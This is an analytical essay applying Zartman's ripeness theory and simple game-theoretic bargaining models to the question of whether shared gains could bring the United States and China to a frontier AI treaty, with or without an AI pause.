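# Can shared gains bring states to an AI agreement without a painful deadlock? The mutually enticing opportunity in ripeness theory

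## Ripeness theory and the idea of a mutually enticing opportunity

Ripeness theory is an account of when the parties to a conflict become open to serious negotiation. The political scientist I. William Zartman first set it out in the 1980s, drawing on wars and the diplomacy that ended them. He argued that enemies begin to negotiate seriously when neither can win, the deadlock hurts both, and both think they can negotiate a way out. Proposals that have been available for years then start to look acceptable. Zartman later added a more hopeful idea, the mutually enticing opportunity, which is a proposed settlement that each party thinks would serve its needs and interests better than the status quo.

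The idea is relevant to a possible treaty limiting the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a treaty would need the United States and China above all, since companies in those two countries build the strongest systems, and probably also the handful of states that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable frontier AI, by a company, a state or several states. If a pause came before a treaty and worked, the race would frighten governments less, and if Zartman is right about pain, they would lose much of their reason to negotiate anything lasting. Could shared gains, such as money, access to the technology or joint research, give them a reason instead?

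Zartman doubted that the attraction of shared gains could open negotiations without a painful deadlock, but he held firmly that negotiations need that attraction to conclude. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

### What makes a conflict ripe

In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) compared his approach with an older one, which holds that settlement depends on the substance of the proposals and that the parties will agree once the right compromise is found. Without rejecting this view, he argued that good terms achieve nothing until the moment is ripe, and he tried to define a ripe moment.

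The first component of ripeness is the mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that both parties find painful and neither can escape by escalating. The pain need not be equal or have the same cause. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps, because it sets a deadline or shows how much worse things could get, but Zartman left it out of the definition. One of his examples is the civil war in El Salvador. In November 1989 the rebels launched the largest offensive of the war and reached the capital, but failed to dislodge the government. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, recalled that the rebels learned they could not spark a popular uprising, and the country's elites learned that the army could not defend them. De Soto thought nobody could seriously envisage a negotiation until then.

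Zartman also described the change in terms of game theory, as a shift in the parties' minds from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. In both games each player can hold firm or yield, which gives four outcomes: T (I hold firm and you yield), R (we both yield), P (we both hold firm) and S (I yield alone). In a prisoner's dilemma a player ranks them T > R > P > S, and so does better by holding firm whatever the other does. In chicken the ranking is T > R > S > P. Deadlock is now the worst outcome, so a player who expects the other to hold firm would rather yield. A hurting stalemate is whatever pushes P below S. It does not determine which player yields, because both still rank T first.

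The second component of ripeness is a way out, the parties' sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side will also look for it. They don't need to have a particular solution in mind. Their sense of a way out depends mostly on the belief that the other side will answer concessions with concessions, which Zartman calls requitement. Parties who lack that belief may be in great pain and still see no way out.

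Both components are perceptions. A hurting stalemate exists only if leaders believe they are in one, however obvious the impasse is to others, and their belief is enough even if the evidence is flimsy. A mediator can therefore help ripen a conflict by persuasion, and a stubborn leader can keep it unripe by refusing to consider the evidence. Leaders can also respond to pain they expect in the future. In South Africa between 1990 and 1994, the two sides negotiated more because of a catastrophe they saw coming than because of casualties they had already suffered. The worst harms from AI are also forecasts, so two governments that expected a disaster from their race could be in a hurting stalemate before anybody had died. But they would also have to believe that neither could escape by racing harder, and a government that thinks it is ahead has little reason to believe that.

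Zartman's first proposition is that ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to begin. Someone also has to seize the moment, and often nobody does. Parties sometimes meet to rest and rearm or to placate an outside power, but Zartman does not count such meetings as serious. Pain can also backfire, as it did during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, when American pressure gave Iran's leaders a justification for holding out. The theory also cannot predict when a conflict will become ripe. In *The Combined Ripeness Model*, a survey of the field, Gunter (2011) writes that the biggest criticism of ripeness is that most of its signs show only in retrospect. Gunter discusses the Philippines and Northern Ireland, where observers misjudged one conflict as ripe and the other as unripe.

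Zartman built the theory for conflicts between two parties. Gunter asks, with the war in Afghanistan in mind, how many members of an alliance must feel the stalemate before their side counts as hurting. The same question arises within a single state. Zartman reports Stephen Stedman's finding that, in the talks that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, only some factions had to perceive the stalemate, and the military's perception mattered most. An AI treaty would raise this problem too, because the companies that build frontier systems, the ministries that want them and the officials who fear them could all judge the same race differently, and it is unclear whose pain would count.

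### Two gaps in the theory

By 2000 Zartman had identified two limits of his own theory, and both led him towards attraction.

In ripeness theory, ripeness depends on conflict getting worse. If parties negotiate only from a painful deadlock, diplomacy that tries to prevent a conflict has poor prospects, because nobody is hurting yet. Anyone who wants to ripen the conflict must let it escalate until it reaches a deadlock, and then until the deadlock becomes painful. As Zartman put it, "the ripe moment becomes the godchild of brinkmanship." This is grim advice for a war, and it may be useless for frontier AI, since people who want a pause want it precisely because they doubt that anyone could recover from the catastrophe that would make the parties willing to negotiate.

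The other limit is that ripeness theory explains only how talks begin. A hurting stalemate can bring two sides to negotiate, but the theory doesn't explain whether they will reach an agreement. Zartman complained that critics often missed this restriction, though he accepted that people would also want an explanation of success, and asked whether the theory could be extended to the whole process.

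### Attraction as a way into talks

Zartman gathered several suggestions about what might lead parties to negotiate without the pressure of a painful deadlock. The deadlock might be tiring rather than painful. The parties might discover a new chance to share power, or each might think that it could win with fewer losses through a deal than through fighting. A persistent mediator might offer them better relations with itself. Or the dispute might have lost its importance and no longer justify the bad relations it caused. "Few examples have been found in reality," he wrote of such openings in general, but he named the opening of the Madrid peace process on the Middle East as one. He listed border disputes that gave way to the prospect of joint development as another possible case.

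He held the same view in a later essay, *Ripeness revisited*. He considered whether there might be two types of ripeness, one negative and one positive, but found the positive mechanism still unclear because there were so few cases. Attractive openings did not seem to play a major or frequent part in starting negotiations.

The scarcity of examples of mutually enticing opportunities is real evidence about wars that have already gone on for a long time, but weak evidence about disputes in general. Zartman himself notes that researchers have made few if any studies of early settlements, although an enormous number of potential conflicts never become severe. The literature he draws on consists mostly of long and bloody wars, so disputes that a good offer settled in their first year would hardly appear in it.

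Zartman's account is also slightly inconsistent. He makes ripeness necessary for negotiations and defines it as a hurting stalemate together with a way out. A single genuine case of talks opened by attraction alone would mean that a hurting stalemate is not necessary, even if it is a common route into talks. He seems to have seen this, since he closed his 2000 chapter by hoping that an enticing opportunity might one day become "the other entry door to negotiation".

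Few of his suggestions fit the United States and China. No outside mediator has enough to offer either of them, and the issue is far from stale. The remaining opportunity is to share something that neither government could have, or have safely, on its own.

### Attraction as a condition for finishing

The enticing opportunity matters far more at the end of a negotiation than at the start. In Proposition 6, Zartman states that perceiving one is necessary but not sufficient for carrying talks through to "the successful conclusion of a conflict". He reasons that pain only motivates parties to stop the pain, so the motive disappears once the pain stops. Unless the negotiators have by then designed a future that each side prefers, the parties will reconsider, hope again for a unilateral win and drop out.

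*Ripeness revisited* divides the possible products of a negotiation into agreeing formulas and resolving formulas. An agreeing formula is the minimum on which the parties can settle, usually a ceasefire that ends or suspends the violence. A resolving formula deals with the issues of the conflict. Zartman admits a large grey area between the two. His examples of agreements that stopped at the minimum include the 1984 Lusaka agreement in southern Africa and the 1994 ceasefire in Karabakh, and he expects such settlements to break down as soon as one party thinks it can break the stalemate. Several resolving formulas may be available at once, all fair by some outside standard, but at any moment at most one, the mutually enticing opportunity, is attractive enough to draw the parties in.

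By these definitions, an AI pause is an agreeing formula, because it suspends the dangerous activity but leaves open who may build what, who inspects it, and who profits. A treaty that settled those questions would be a resolving formula. Proposition 6 therefore applies to the treaty and is at most a weak objection to the pause.

In 2000 Zartman wrote that the push of the stalemate has to be "replaced" by the pull of an attractive settlement. In *Ripeness revisited* he wrote that the push has to be "accompanied" by the pull, and that the parties must keep the pressure of the stalemate alive while they talk. This change matters a good deal for what a pause would do. On the earlier wording, a pause does no harm to negotiations already under way if the terms become attractive in time. On the later wording, losing the pressure is a problem until the agreement is signed and even afterwards, since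 Zartman thinks the possibility of renewed fighting keeps the parties to a peace process honest.

Zartman's later view comes from his study of civil wars, where he treats a settlement as a trade. Rebels offer an end to violence in return for a share of power and redress of their grievances. They seldom grant a lasting ceasefire early, because it would give up their only bargaining asset before they had gained anything for it. Zartman adds that states can accept truces more easily, since a state goes on existing when the fighting stops. An early pause is therefore less reckless for two governments than for a guerrilla army. Still, if a state's main bargaining asset in a treaty is its own restraint, a pause gives up some of that asset before the treaty is agreed.

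### Needs, the status quo and the comfortable stalemate

*Ripeness revisited* describes two comparisons that parties make to judge whether a formula is enticing. A party first compares the proposal with its own needs and interests. Zartman regards these as fairly fixed, but thinks a party can more easily change its stated goals, its definition of the conflict and its estimate of what it could ever obtain. A settlement becomes possible when the parties can reduce their goals to what is attainable without giving up what they need.

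The second comparison is with the status quo value, which is what the party expects to get without an agreement. The proposal starts at a disadvantage here because the parties know the present situation, whereas a settlement is uncertain and requires a risky decision. If the present is not painful, they can keep their options open by doing nothing. Zartman describes a deadlock that the parties can live with as a soft, stable, self-serving stalemate, or simply a comfortable one.

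His review of failed negotiations suggests that parties often refuse a deal when they can tolerate the status quo. In Angola, Mozambique, Sudan, El Salvador, Lebanon, Macedonia and Costa Rica, one or both parties turned down the formula they later accepted. They mostly refused because they could bear the conflict, not because they expected to win. Sometimes they could bear it because foreign backers paid for it and the population suffered more than the leadership. These cases suggest that good terms alone may not produce an agreement. The formula was much the same when the parties refused it and when they accepted it, so something else must largely explain why they changed their minds, and the obvious candidate is the value of the status quo. A comfortable AI pause could raise that value for both governments at once.

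Some parties will not agree to any formula. Zartman calls them spoilers, for whom only winning is better than the status quo. A government would come close to this description if it believed that the first state to build a decisively superior AI would dominate the rest, and expected to be that state.

Zartman distinguishes three ways to make the terms of an agreement more attractive. In concession, each side gives ground on a single item. Compensation brings in additional items to trade, and construction reframes the issue so that the outcome meets both sides' needs. He thinks concession alone will rarely produce a mutually enticing opportunity. Offers of shared AI benefits are compensation in this sense, and a joint research project might count as construction. He also reports, with some regret, that in the cases he reviewed threats of loss worked better than inducements, and that aid packages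 were offered only alongside negative pressure.

### Mitchell, Haass, Ohlson and Pruitt

Christopher Mitchell's four models of the right moment, from 1995, put attraction on the same footing as pain. *Does Successful Diplomacy Rely on ‘Ripe Moments’?*, a student essay published by E-International Relations, summarizes them. Two, the hurting stalemate and the imminent catastrophe, are close to Zartman's ideas. In the entrapment model, leaders keep committing resources because they have already committed so much, until they see that their losses are out of proportion to anything they could win. In the enticing opportunity model, leaders respond to rewards such as prestige, financial advantage or a share of power that they can get with smaller losses through a deal than through war. Zartman, who drew on Mitchell for his own account of enticement, concluded that the four situations do not occur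 equally often.

In 1990, Richard Haass proposed conditions for ripeness that did not include a stalemate. As Gunter summarises them, ripeness requires a shared perception that an accord is desirable, leaders strong enough to compromise or too weak to avoid it, leaders who can persuade their constituents that the deal serves the national interest, and an acceptable process. Haass considered exhaustion helpful but not necessary. An attractive opportunity could satisfy his first condition as well as a painful stalemate could. This version is less precise, and Zartman objected that it no longer distinguishes ripeness from the resolution it is supposed to explain.

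Ohlson (2008), in *Understanding Causes of War and Peace*, treats the enticing opportunity as something to explain. In his framework for wars within states, peace comes in degrees, from a mutually hurting stalemate through mutually enticing opportunities to what he calls mutually obtained rewards. Parties move along this scale as their reasons for fighting, their resources for it and their resolve change, which he reduces to wanting to, being able to and daring to. Applied to an AI agreement, this framework suggests that a pause changes little except resolve if it leaves the reasons and resources for racing untouched, including the chips and the research staff. It also suggests that an attractive promise is only the middle of the process, because a durable peace needs rewards that the parties have actually obtained.

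The social psychologist Dean Pruitt made the most thorough revision of ripeness theory. In *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, Pruitt (2005) replaced joint conditions that are either present or absent with variables that describe one party at a time. In this revised version, called readiness theory, a party's readiness grows with its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will succeed. In *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, Pruitt (2015) traces motivation to a party's sense that it is not winning, or is losing, and that the conflict brings intolerable costs or risks. Pressure from powerful third parties can also increase readiness. Exploratory contacts require less readiness than formal negotiation.

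Looking at each party separately is useful where two governments feel very different amounts of pain. Cantekin's *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution* recommends assessing readiness first, to understand each party, and then ripeness, to see whether the two parties' readiness coincides. Pruitt also looked below the level of the state. In his version, as the research service GSDRC summarises it, ripeness is the breadth of a "central coalition" of ready individuals and groups on both sides. Such a coalition might form among officials and researchers in Washington and Beijing long before either government as a whole is ready.

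Readiness theory does not directly support the idea that attraction can substitute for pain. Pruitt still holds that parties to a severe conflict need both motivation and optimism unless third-party pressure is overwhelming, and a pause reduces motivation by lowering costs and risks. But his distinction between positive and negative interdependence bears closely on shared gains. Parties are positively interdependent when each needs the other's help to reach an important goal, and negatively interdependent when each can only offer to stop harming the other. In the three peace processes he compared, positively interdependent parties had direct, friendly contact before negotiations, while parties without that interdependence spent years exchanging messages through intermediaries. Three cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that a bargain consisting only of mutual restraint does little to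 build trust, and that a common project might do more. Pruitt also warns that the Palestine Liberation Organization may have done less for Israel after their last implementing agreement because it no longer depended on Israeli help, which suggests that a benefit stops being a reason to comply once it has been delivered in full.

### Is the concept circular?

A deal counts as enticing if the parties find it attractive enough to accept. If the main evidence for this is that they accepted it, Proposition 6 amounts to little more than the claim that parties accept the deals they accept. Several critics, including Marieke Kleiboer, had already made this criticism of ripeness as a whole.

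Zartman has a good answer, for the hurting stalemate, to the objection that ripeness is identical to its results. He replies that researchers can identify ripeness independently of what happens later. They can look for casualty figures, material costs, and leaders' statements that they are in pain, at an impasse, or think the other side would deal. Moments can be ripe and pass unused, which would be impossible if ripeness simply meant successful negotiation.

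Zartman's answer for the enticing opportunity is weaker, as he nearly admits. *Ripeness revisited* concedes that the definition is "unavoidably soft, judgmental and conclusionary". Zartman compares it with the standard definition of power, the ability to move another party in an intended direction, which social scientists use even though it also depends on the outcome. He argues that the concept is useful because it shows negotiators which elements they must supply. An outsider can judge whether a formula fits the conflict, and therefore whether the parties should see their interest in it, but cannot tell whether they will see it.

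That is a fair defence of a checklist for diplomats, but it does not make Proposition 6 testable. If a ceasefire collapses and the analyst concludes that no enticing opportunity can have existed, the reasoning is circular again. Researchers could avoid this by measuring attraction with evidence from before the signing, such as what leaders said in private about the terms, what they expected to happen without a deal, and whether they turned down other offers of similar worth. Attractive terms that parties refused would then be as informative as those they accepted. The claim that attraction can open talks is easier to check, since a historian can ask whether the parties were in a painful deadlock when they first sat down. Research has not gone far on either question. *Rethinking ripeness* (2023), a book chapter on the search for enticing opportunities, still listed stalemates, opportunities,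 mutuality and risk as needing more study.

### Mild conflicts and lopsided ones

Zartman held that talks need a hurting stalemate, except in the rare case where an opportunity is attractive enough to draw parties in by itself. In a 2022 article in *Ethnopolitics*, Alan J. Kuperman argues that two more exceptions follow from the theory's logic.

In a lopsided war, the weaker side may offer large concessions to end its losses, and the stronger may accept them to avoid having to fight on to total victory. The two sides can therefore negotiate even though only one is hurting. An AI race could come to resemble this if one state built up an overwhelming lead, though that state might see little reason to restrain itself as part of the bargain.

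The other concerns mild conflicts. Kuperman argues that wartime sacrifice makes people too angry to weigh a compromise, and that only the hopeless suffering of a stalemate brings them back to calculation. A conflict that never aroused such feelings would not need a stalemate first. The AI rivalry looks mild in this respect, since American and Chinese leaders have no war dead to avenge over AI and no emotion stops them from weighing a proposal. Zartman himself lends this some support, because he thinks problem-solving is relatively easy to begin while a conflict is still at a low level.

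Yet the exception depends on why one thinks stalemates matter. Zartman's main explanation is a cost-benefit one, in which parties look for an alternative when their present course hurts. On that reading, a stalemate in a mild conflict may be the easiest kind to tolerate. Kuperman also says that emotion adds to obstacles that even calm parties would face, which are poor information about each other and the difficulty of making credible promises. Both are severe in AI, where the decisive work happens inside data centres and a state that cheats might gain a great deal before anyone noticed. Although feelings may be mild, governments see the stakes as high because each can regard the other's lead as a threat to its security. Two governments in that position could discuss a treaty calmly for years without either having a reason to sign it.

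## When shared gains are enough: a bargaining model with and without a pause

Zartman's definition of a mutually enticing opportunity compares a proposed settlement with the status quo, and some simple arithmetic makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a government is deciding whether to sign an AI treaty. The treaty promises a gain worth G, which the government believes it will receive with probability p. In return it makes a concession worth C, such as giving up a line of research or letting in inspectors. If it doesn't sign, it goes on bearing a cost Q from the race. People usually weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so the government multiplies every loss, including Q, by a factor L. It signs if

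pG − LC > −LQ, or equivalently G > L(C − Q) / p.

The term −LQ is the status quo value, and an offer is mutually enticing when the condition holds for both governments at once.

The numbers here and below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for any government. Let p be 0.8 and C be 10, and let L be 2.25, which is a common laboratory estimate for individuals. If the race costs the government 10, as much as the concession, any positive gain is enough. If a pause cuts that cost to 2, the gain must exceed 22.5. If the status quo costs nothing, the gain must exceed 28.1. An offer worth 15 would therefore succeed during the race but fail during the pause.

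These results assume that the government values gains and losses separately, so it counts the whole concession as a loss even when the gain outweighs it. If it considered only the net result, it would face an 80 percent chance of ending up with G − 10 and a 20 percent chance of giving up 10 for nothing. The gain would then have to exceed 10 when the status quo brings a loss of 2, and about 15.6 when it brings no loss. The pause would still raise the gain needed for a deal, but by much less.

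A government that looks ahead will open serious talks only if it expects some deal to pass this test by enough to justify the effort of negotiating. A large enough gain can meet that standard even when Q is zero, so a painful deadlock is not logically necessary for talks to begin. Zartman may have found few examples because gains that large are rare.

His other claim, that negotiations need attraction to conclude, fits the model less well. If the race hurts a government more than the concession would, it will sign even without any gain. But the pain stops once the treaty works, and the government can then reconsider every year whether to stay. If leaving would restart the race, Q is still 10 and it stays. If it thinks the rivalry would stay quiet after it left, Q is 2 and it needs the 22.5 to stay. So governments may not need attraction to sign a treaty but may still need it to remain in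 one.

### Why waiting can pay

The acceptance condition leaves out time and treats the treaty as a single offer. In practice, both sides usually prefer any of several possible treaties to none, but each wants the one that favours it. Both may then hold out, even though both would gain by signing. Game theorists model this as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and the first to give in lets the other have the better terms.

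In the symmetric case, the better share is worth V more than the worse one, and each side loses c for each year of waiting. In equilibrium, a government must be indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. The other side must therefore give in at a yearly rate of c/V, which makes the expected gain from waiting equal to the loss. Since both sides give in at this rate, the combined rate is 2c/V and the expected delay is V/(2c) years. With V = 10, the expected delay is 2.5 years if c = 2 and 10 years if c = 0.5.

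Shared gains can restore the urgency that a pause takes away. If a treaty would bring each side 1.5 a year, what each side loses by waiting rises from 0.5 to 2 a year, and the expected delay falls back to 2.5 years. The gain has to be a conditional benefit, one that a party receives only if it joins the agreement and complies with it, because a benefit that arrives before signing gives nobody a reason to hurry.

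The two sides must also have agreed how to divide the gain. If they are still arguing over who hosts a joint laboratory or owns its patents, V rises. When the cost of waiting is 0.5, doubling V to 20 lengthens the delay from 10 years to 20. A package that raised V to 20 and the cost of waiting to 2 would shorten the delay from 10 years to 5, but that is still twice as long as it would be if the division were already agreed.

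The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that when states care more about the future, a treaty is easier to enforce but harder to agree on. The standard view was that such states cooperate more easily because each can punish cheating later, but Fearon pointed out that states must choose an agreement before they can enforce it. In his model, they first hold out over two possible deals in a war of attrition, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. His V is the present value of the difference between the deals, and his cost of waiting includes the forgone benefits of even the worse one. When leaders discount the future less, V rises and the cost of waiting falls, so they hold out longer.

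In one of Fearon's examples, leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year and the losses from waiting are large relative to the stakes. The two sides then agree within a year about 63 percent of the time in the slowest equilibrium. By the same formula, halving the discount rate doubles the average wait from one year to two. Fearon also finds that states should settle faster when an agreement will matter only briefly. This suggests that Washington and Beijing might find a two-year AI treaty easier to negotiate than a permanent one, though they would soon have to bargain again.

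Fearon's historical case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it without getting enough in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly, but that it was still worth waiting for better terms. Fearon grants that poor monitoring was also an obstacle, but he thinks the dispute over terms was a bigger one. A government that believes it leads in AI chips could reason the same way Dulles did.

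Deadlines can break such a standoff if the negotiators believe they will hold. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. An AI pause with an expiry date would create useful pressure only if both governments expected it to lapse on that date.

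The formula V/(2c) illustrates a mechanism and should not be used as a forecast. Fearon's model allows only two deals, whereas in standard models where negotiators can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, they settle at once. Delay can return when each side hides how much waiting hurts it, because each can then hold out to prove that it can bear the wait.

A comfortable alternative can also weaken enforcement. In Fearon's model, cheating earns a government a per year until the other side notices, after a lag of Δ years, and cooperation then ends for good. A government that discounts the future at rate r will keep a deal worth z a year if

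rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)],

where c is now the yearly cost of living without cooperation. Suppose cheating is worth 20 a year, the deal is worth 0.5 a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If a breakdown costs 2 a year, the deal survives a detection lag of about 14 months. If it costs only 0.5, the lag can be no longer than 6 months. For an AI treaty, this means that a return to racing deters cheating better than a return to a comfortable pause.

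### Promises that a stronger state can break

So far p has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the other government will want to do later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders fight wars when a bargain would leave both sides better off than fighting. One of his answers is that states have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem: both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one will have an incentive to break it later and cannot credibly promise not to.

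*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Its author thinks both problems, especially commitment, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war shortly before one state builds such a system. The commitment problem would also make a peaceful bargain harder. A state that expects to become overwhelmingly strong can promise to share the proceeds, but its rival has reason to doubt that anyone could enforce the promise.

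Repeated dealings don't necessarily help. The political scientist Steven Miller (2024) observes in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once either player can destroy the other. Conditional retaliation works only if the injured party can still retaliate, and if a decisive lead in AI is possible, it may lose that ability early.

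Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation of war, and that researchers should treat them as commitment problems. Two states could in principle draw lots for an indivisible prize, such as a decisive lead in AI, or let one hold it and compensate the other, if each could trust the other to honour the result. Proposals for sharing AI's benefits depend on the same trust, however large the benefits are.

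A pause raises the gain needed for agreement and makes credible delivery more important. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the gain needed during a pause doubles from 22.5 to 45. In a race that hurts as much as the concession would, C − Q is zero, so any positive gain is still enough and p doesn't affect the decision. Comfortable governments therefore need more reliable promises than governments in pain, which can sign on doubtful ones.

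### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

A government may hesitate to accept even a credible gain if its rival gains too. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states seek absolute gains, which leave them better off than before, or relative gains, which leave them better off than their rivals. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to show that a state that cares only about its own welfare will behave as if it cared about relative gains when its circumstances let a stronger rival hurt it. The disagreement therefore need not be about what states want.

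To add this effect to the model, suppose a pause has cut the status quo cost to 2, the treaty gives both governments the same G with the same p, and each feels a fraction k of its rival's expected gain as a loss. The required gain rises from 22.5 to 22.5/(1 − 2.25k), which is about 41 when k is 0.2. Once k reaches four-ninths, no equal gain is large enough, because any increase in G hurts each side through its rival's gain at least as much as it helps directly.

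The kind of gain the parties share therefore matters as much as the amount. Benefit-sharing gives others money, technology or access derived from AI without much changing relative power, so it should keep k low. Sharing medical discoveries is a plausible example. Power-sharing gives others technology or decision rights that do change relative power, so k could be high, especially for the state that starts ahead. Unfortunately, the offers a trailing government wants most are likely to involve power-sharing.

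Fearon treats relative gains as a special case of the commitment problem. In his account, they block a deal only if states can neither promise not to exploit a future advantage nor divide the gains in a way that keeps their relative power the same. He notes, following the political scientist Duncan Snidal, that people who stress relative gains rarely explain why such a division should be impossible. This complaint is reasonable for trade talks, where negotiators can adjust tariffs and quotas, but less reassuring for AI, because nobody knows how much military power a given model or laboratory will eventually provide. Fearon accepts that cautious states might refuse every division when they are uncertain about its effects.

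The number of rivals also matters. If several states compete, a state that refuses a profitable deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. That penalty doesn't exist when there are two dominant rivals, and frontier AI is close to a two-state contest.

Miller takes a harder line, arguing that when states divide something they might fight over, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Any later benefits of good relations are dividends, separate from the division. An AI treaty would contain both elements. A limit on each country's computing power would divide a contested good, while a joint programme that prevents accidents could benefit both countries. The programme's benefits would not prove that computing power was no longer contested.

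### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

If both governments would rather hold back together than race alone, they need much less enticement. In the notation of Zartman's games, governments in a prisoner's dilemma rank the outcomes T > R > P > S, where T is racing alone, R is joint restraint, P is mutual racing and S is holding back alone. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, they rank them R > T > P > S. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a small animal alone. In this game, joint restraint is stable if each side expects it of the other. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither side wants to hold back alone.

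A conditional benefit can turn the first game into the second. If T is 12, R is 10, P is 2 and S is 0, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Adding a benefit of 4 that arrives only if both sides hold back raises R to 14. Restraint is then the better choice for any government that thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. A benefit of 8 would lower that threshold to 25 percent. This is probably the best theoretical argument for attraction, though it works only if the parties can prevent a cheater from collecting the benefit.

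Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that competition between the United States and China already looks more like a stag hunt than a race. They reason that a race is for something only one side can enjoy, whereas one person's use of an AI model does not prevent another's, even though a company can deny access, as OpenAI did to users in China. In their stag hunt, the reward for cooperating is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the threat from the other, and partly the gains from commercial development.

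The game is a stag hunt only if both governments rank joint restraint first, and this argument doesn't establish that either does. Many people can use the same model, but a military lead is valuable because the rival lacks it. The commercial gains that Babic and Wong describe also don't require anyone to stop building more powerful systems. Their essay makes a better case for trade and crisis communication than for a treaty limiting frontier AI.

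Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue more directly from danger. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it invites attack by a rival that is falling behind, makes loss of control more likely, and threatens to concentrate power at home. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes the same way and conclude that cooperation is strategically viable. *The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example of fear overriding this preference. If the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America holds back, and regards the two outcomes as equally terrible, it will build. If a treaty cut the chance of China building to 5 percent, the same reasoning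 would favour restraint.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., May 2026) models the dispute formally. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a state that wins the race faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely, the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the states, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and uncertainty is low, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause only if the other pauses too. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

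Shared gains can help here even when they are not a reward for signing. If the loser of the race could count on 30 percent of the value of winning, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. A credible promise to share with the loser works as insurance and makes a desperate race less attractive. Roussel and colleagues also find that confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, so rapid technical progress may make racing more attractive. In their model, states choose only once, act as single decision-makers and know the true cost of a catastrophe. Real governments have to guess that cost, and their guesses may differ.

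*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) notes that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Beijing ranks the outcomes differently, the two governments may not be playing either of the symmetrical games. But Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a moratorium cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Governments have reasons to hide their preferences, and neither public rhetoric nor corporate plans establish what they would do under a treaty.

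### A company's pause, one state's pause and a joint pause

Pauses differ in whose pain they reduce. The table applies the acceptance condition to several cases, with p, C and L unchanged and assumed values for the pain of the status quo.

| Situation | Cost of the status quo | Gain needed to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Race without a pause | 10 for each state | any positive gain |
| One company pauses | 9 for each state | more than 2.8 |
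| One state pauses | 12 for that state, 3 for its rival | none for that state, more than 19.7 for its rival |
| Verified joint pause | 2 for each state | more than 22.5 |
| Joint pause with an even chance of collapse | 6 for each state | more than 11.3 |
| Joint pause that is itself painful | 5 for each state | more than 14.1 |

When one company pauses, its competitors carry on, so the two governments feel almost as much pressure as before. Most of the harm falls on the company, which loses revenue while its rivals catch up. It can escape by resuming work or by persuading its government to bind everyone else. Such a pause does little damage to the prospects of a treaty, though it would do more if the company were so far ahead that stopping it slowed frontier AI development as a whole.

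A pause by one state makes the bargain unequal, because that state worries about losing its lead while its rival faces less danger and gains time. The delay may not change much, because in the simplest war of attrition it depends on the sum of both sides' losses from waiting. If one side loses 3 a year and the other 0.5, the expected delay with V = 10 is about 2.9 years. The terms of the deal are a greater worry, because in the version of Fearon's model where each side hides how much it loses by waiting, the side that loses less holds out longer and is more likely to get the better deal.

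The model by Roussel and colleagues contains a similar danger, which they call Subversion. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Critics of a moratorium similarly warn that a unilateral American stop would give China an enormous advantage. There is a good reply if the underlying game is a stag hunt. A state that makes a real sacrifice by pausing gives evidence that it prefers joint restraint, which may be what its rival needed to know. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would take advantage of the pause.

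A verified joint pause treats both sides alike and removes the most pain, so on these numbers it raises the gain required for a treaty the most. But it may also reduce the concession, C. If both governments have already stopped and a treaty would ask only a little more of them, C might be 4 instead of 10, and the required gain would fall to 5.6. However, a government that accepted the pause because it could end it at any time may see losing that freedom as the main concession, and C would then hardly fall.

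Governments also consider what might follow a pause. If they think a quiet pause has an even chance of collapsing into a race, its expected harm is 6, halfway between 2 for a quiet pause and 10 for a race, and the required gain is about 11.3. A temporary pause therefore keeps some of the pressure to negotiate, as long as both sides still believe the race would be terrible.

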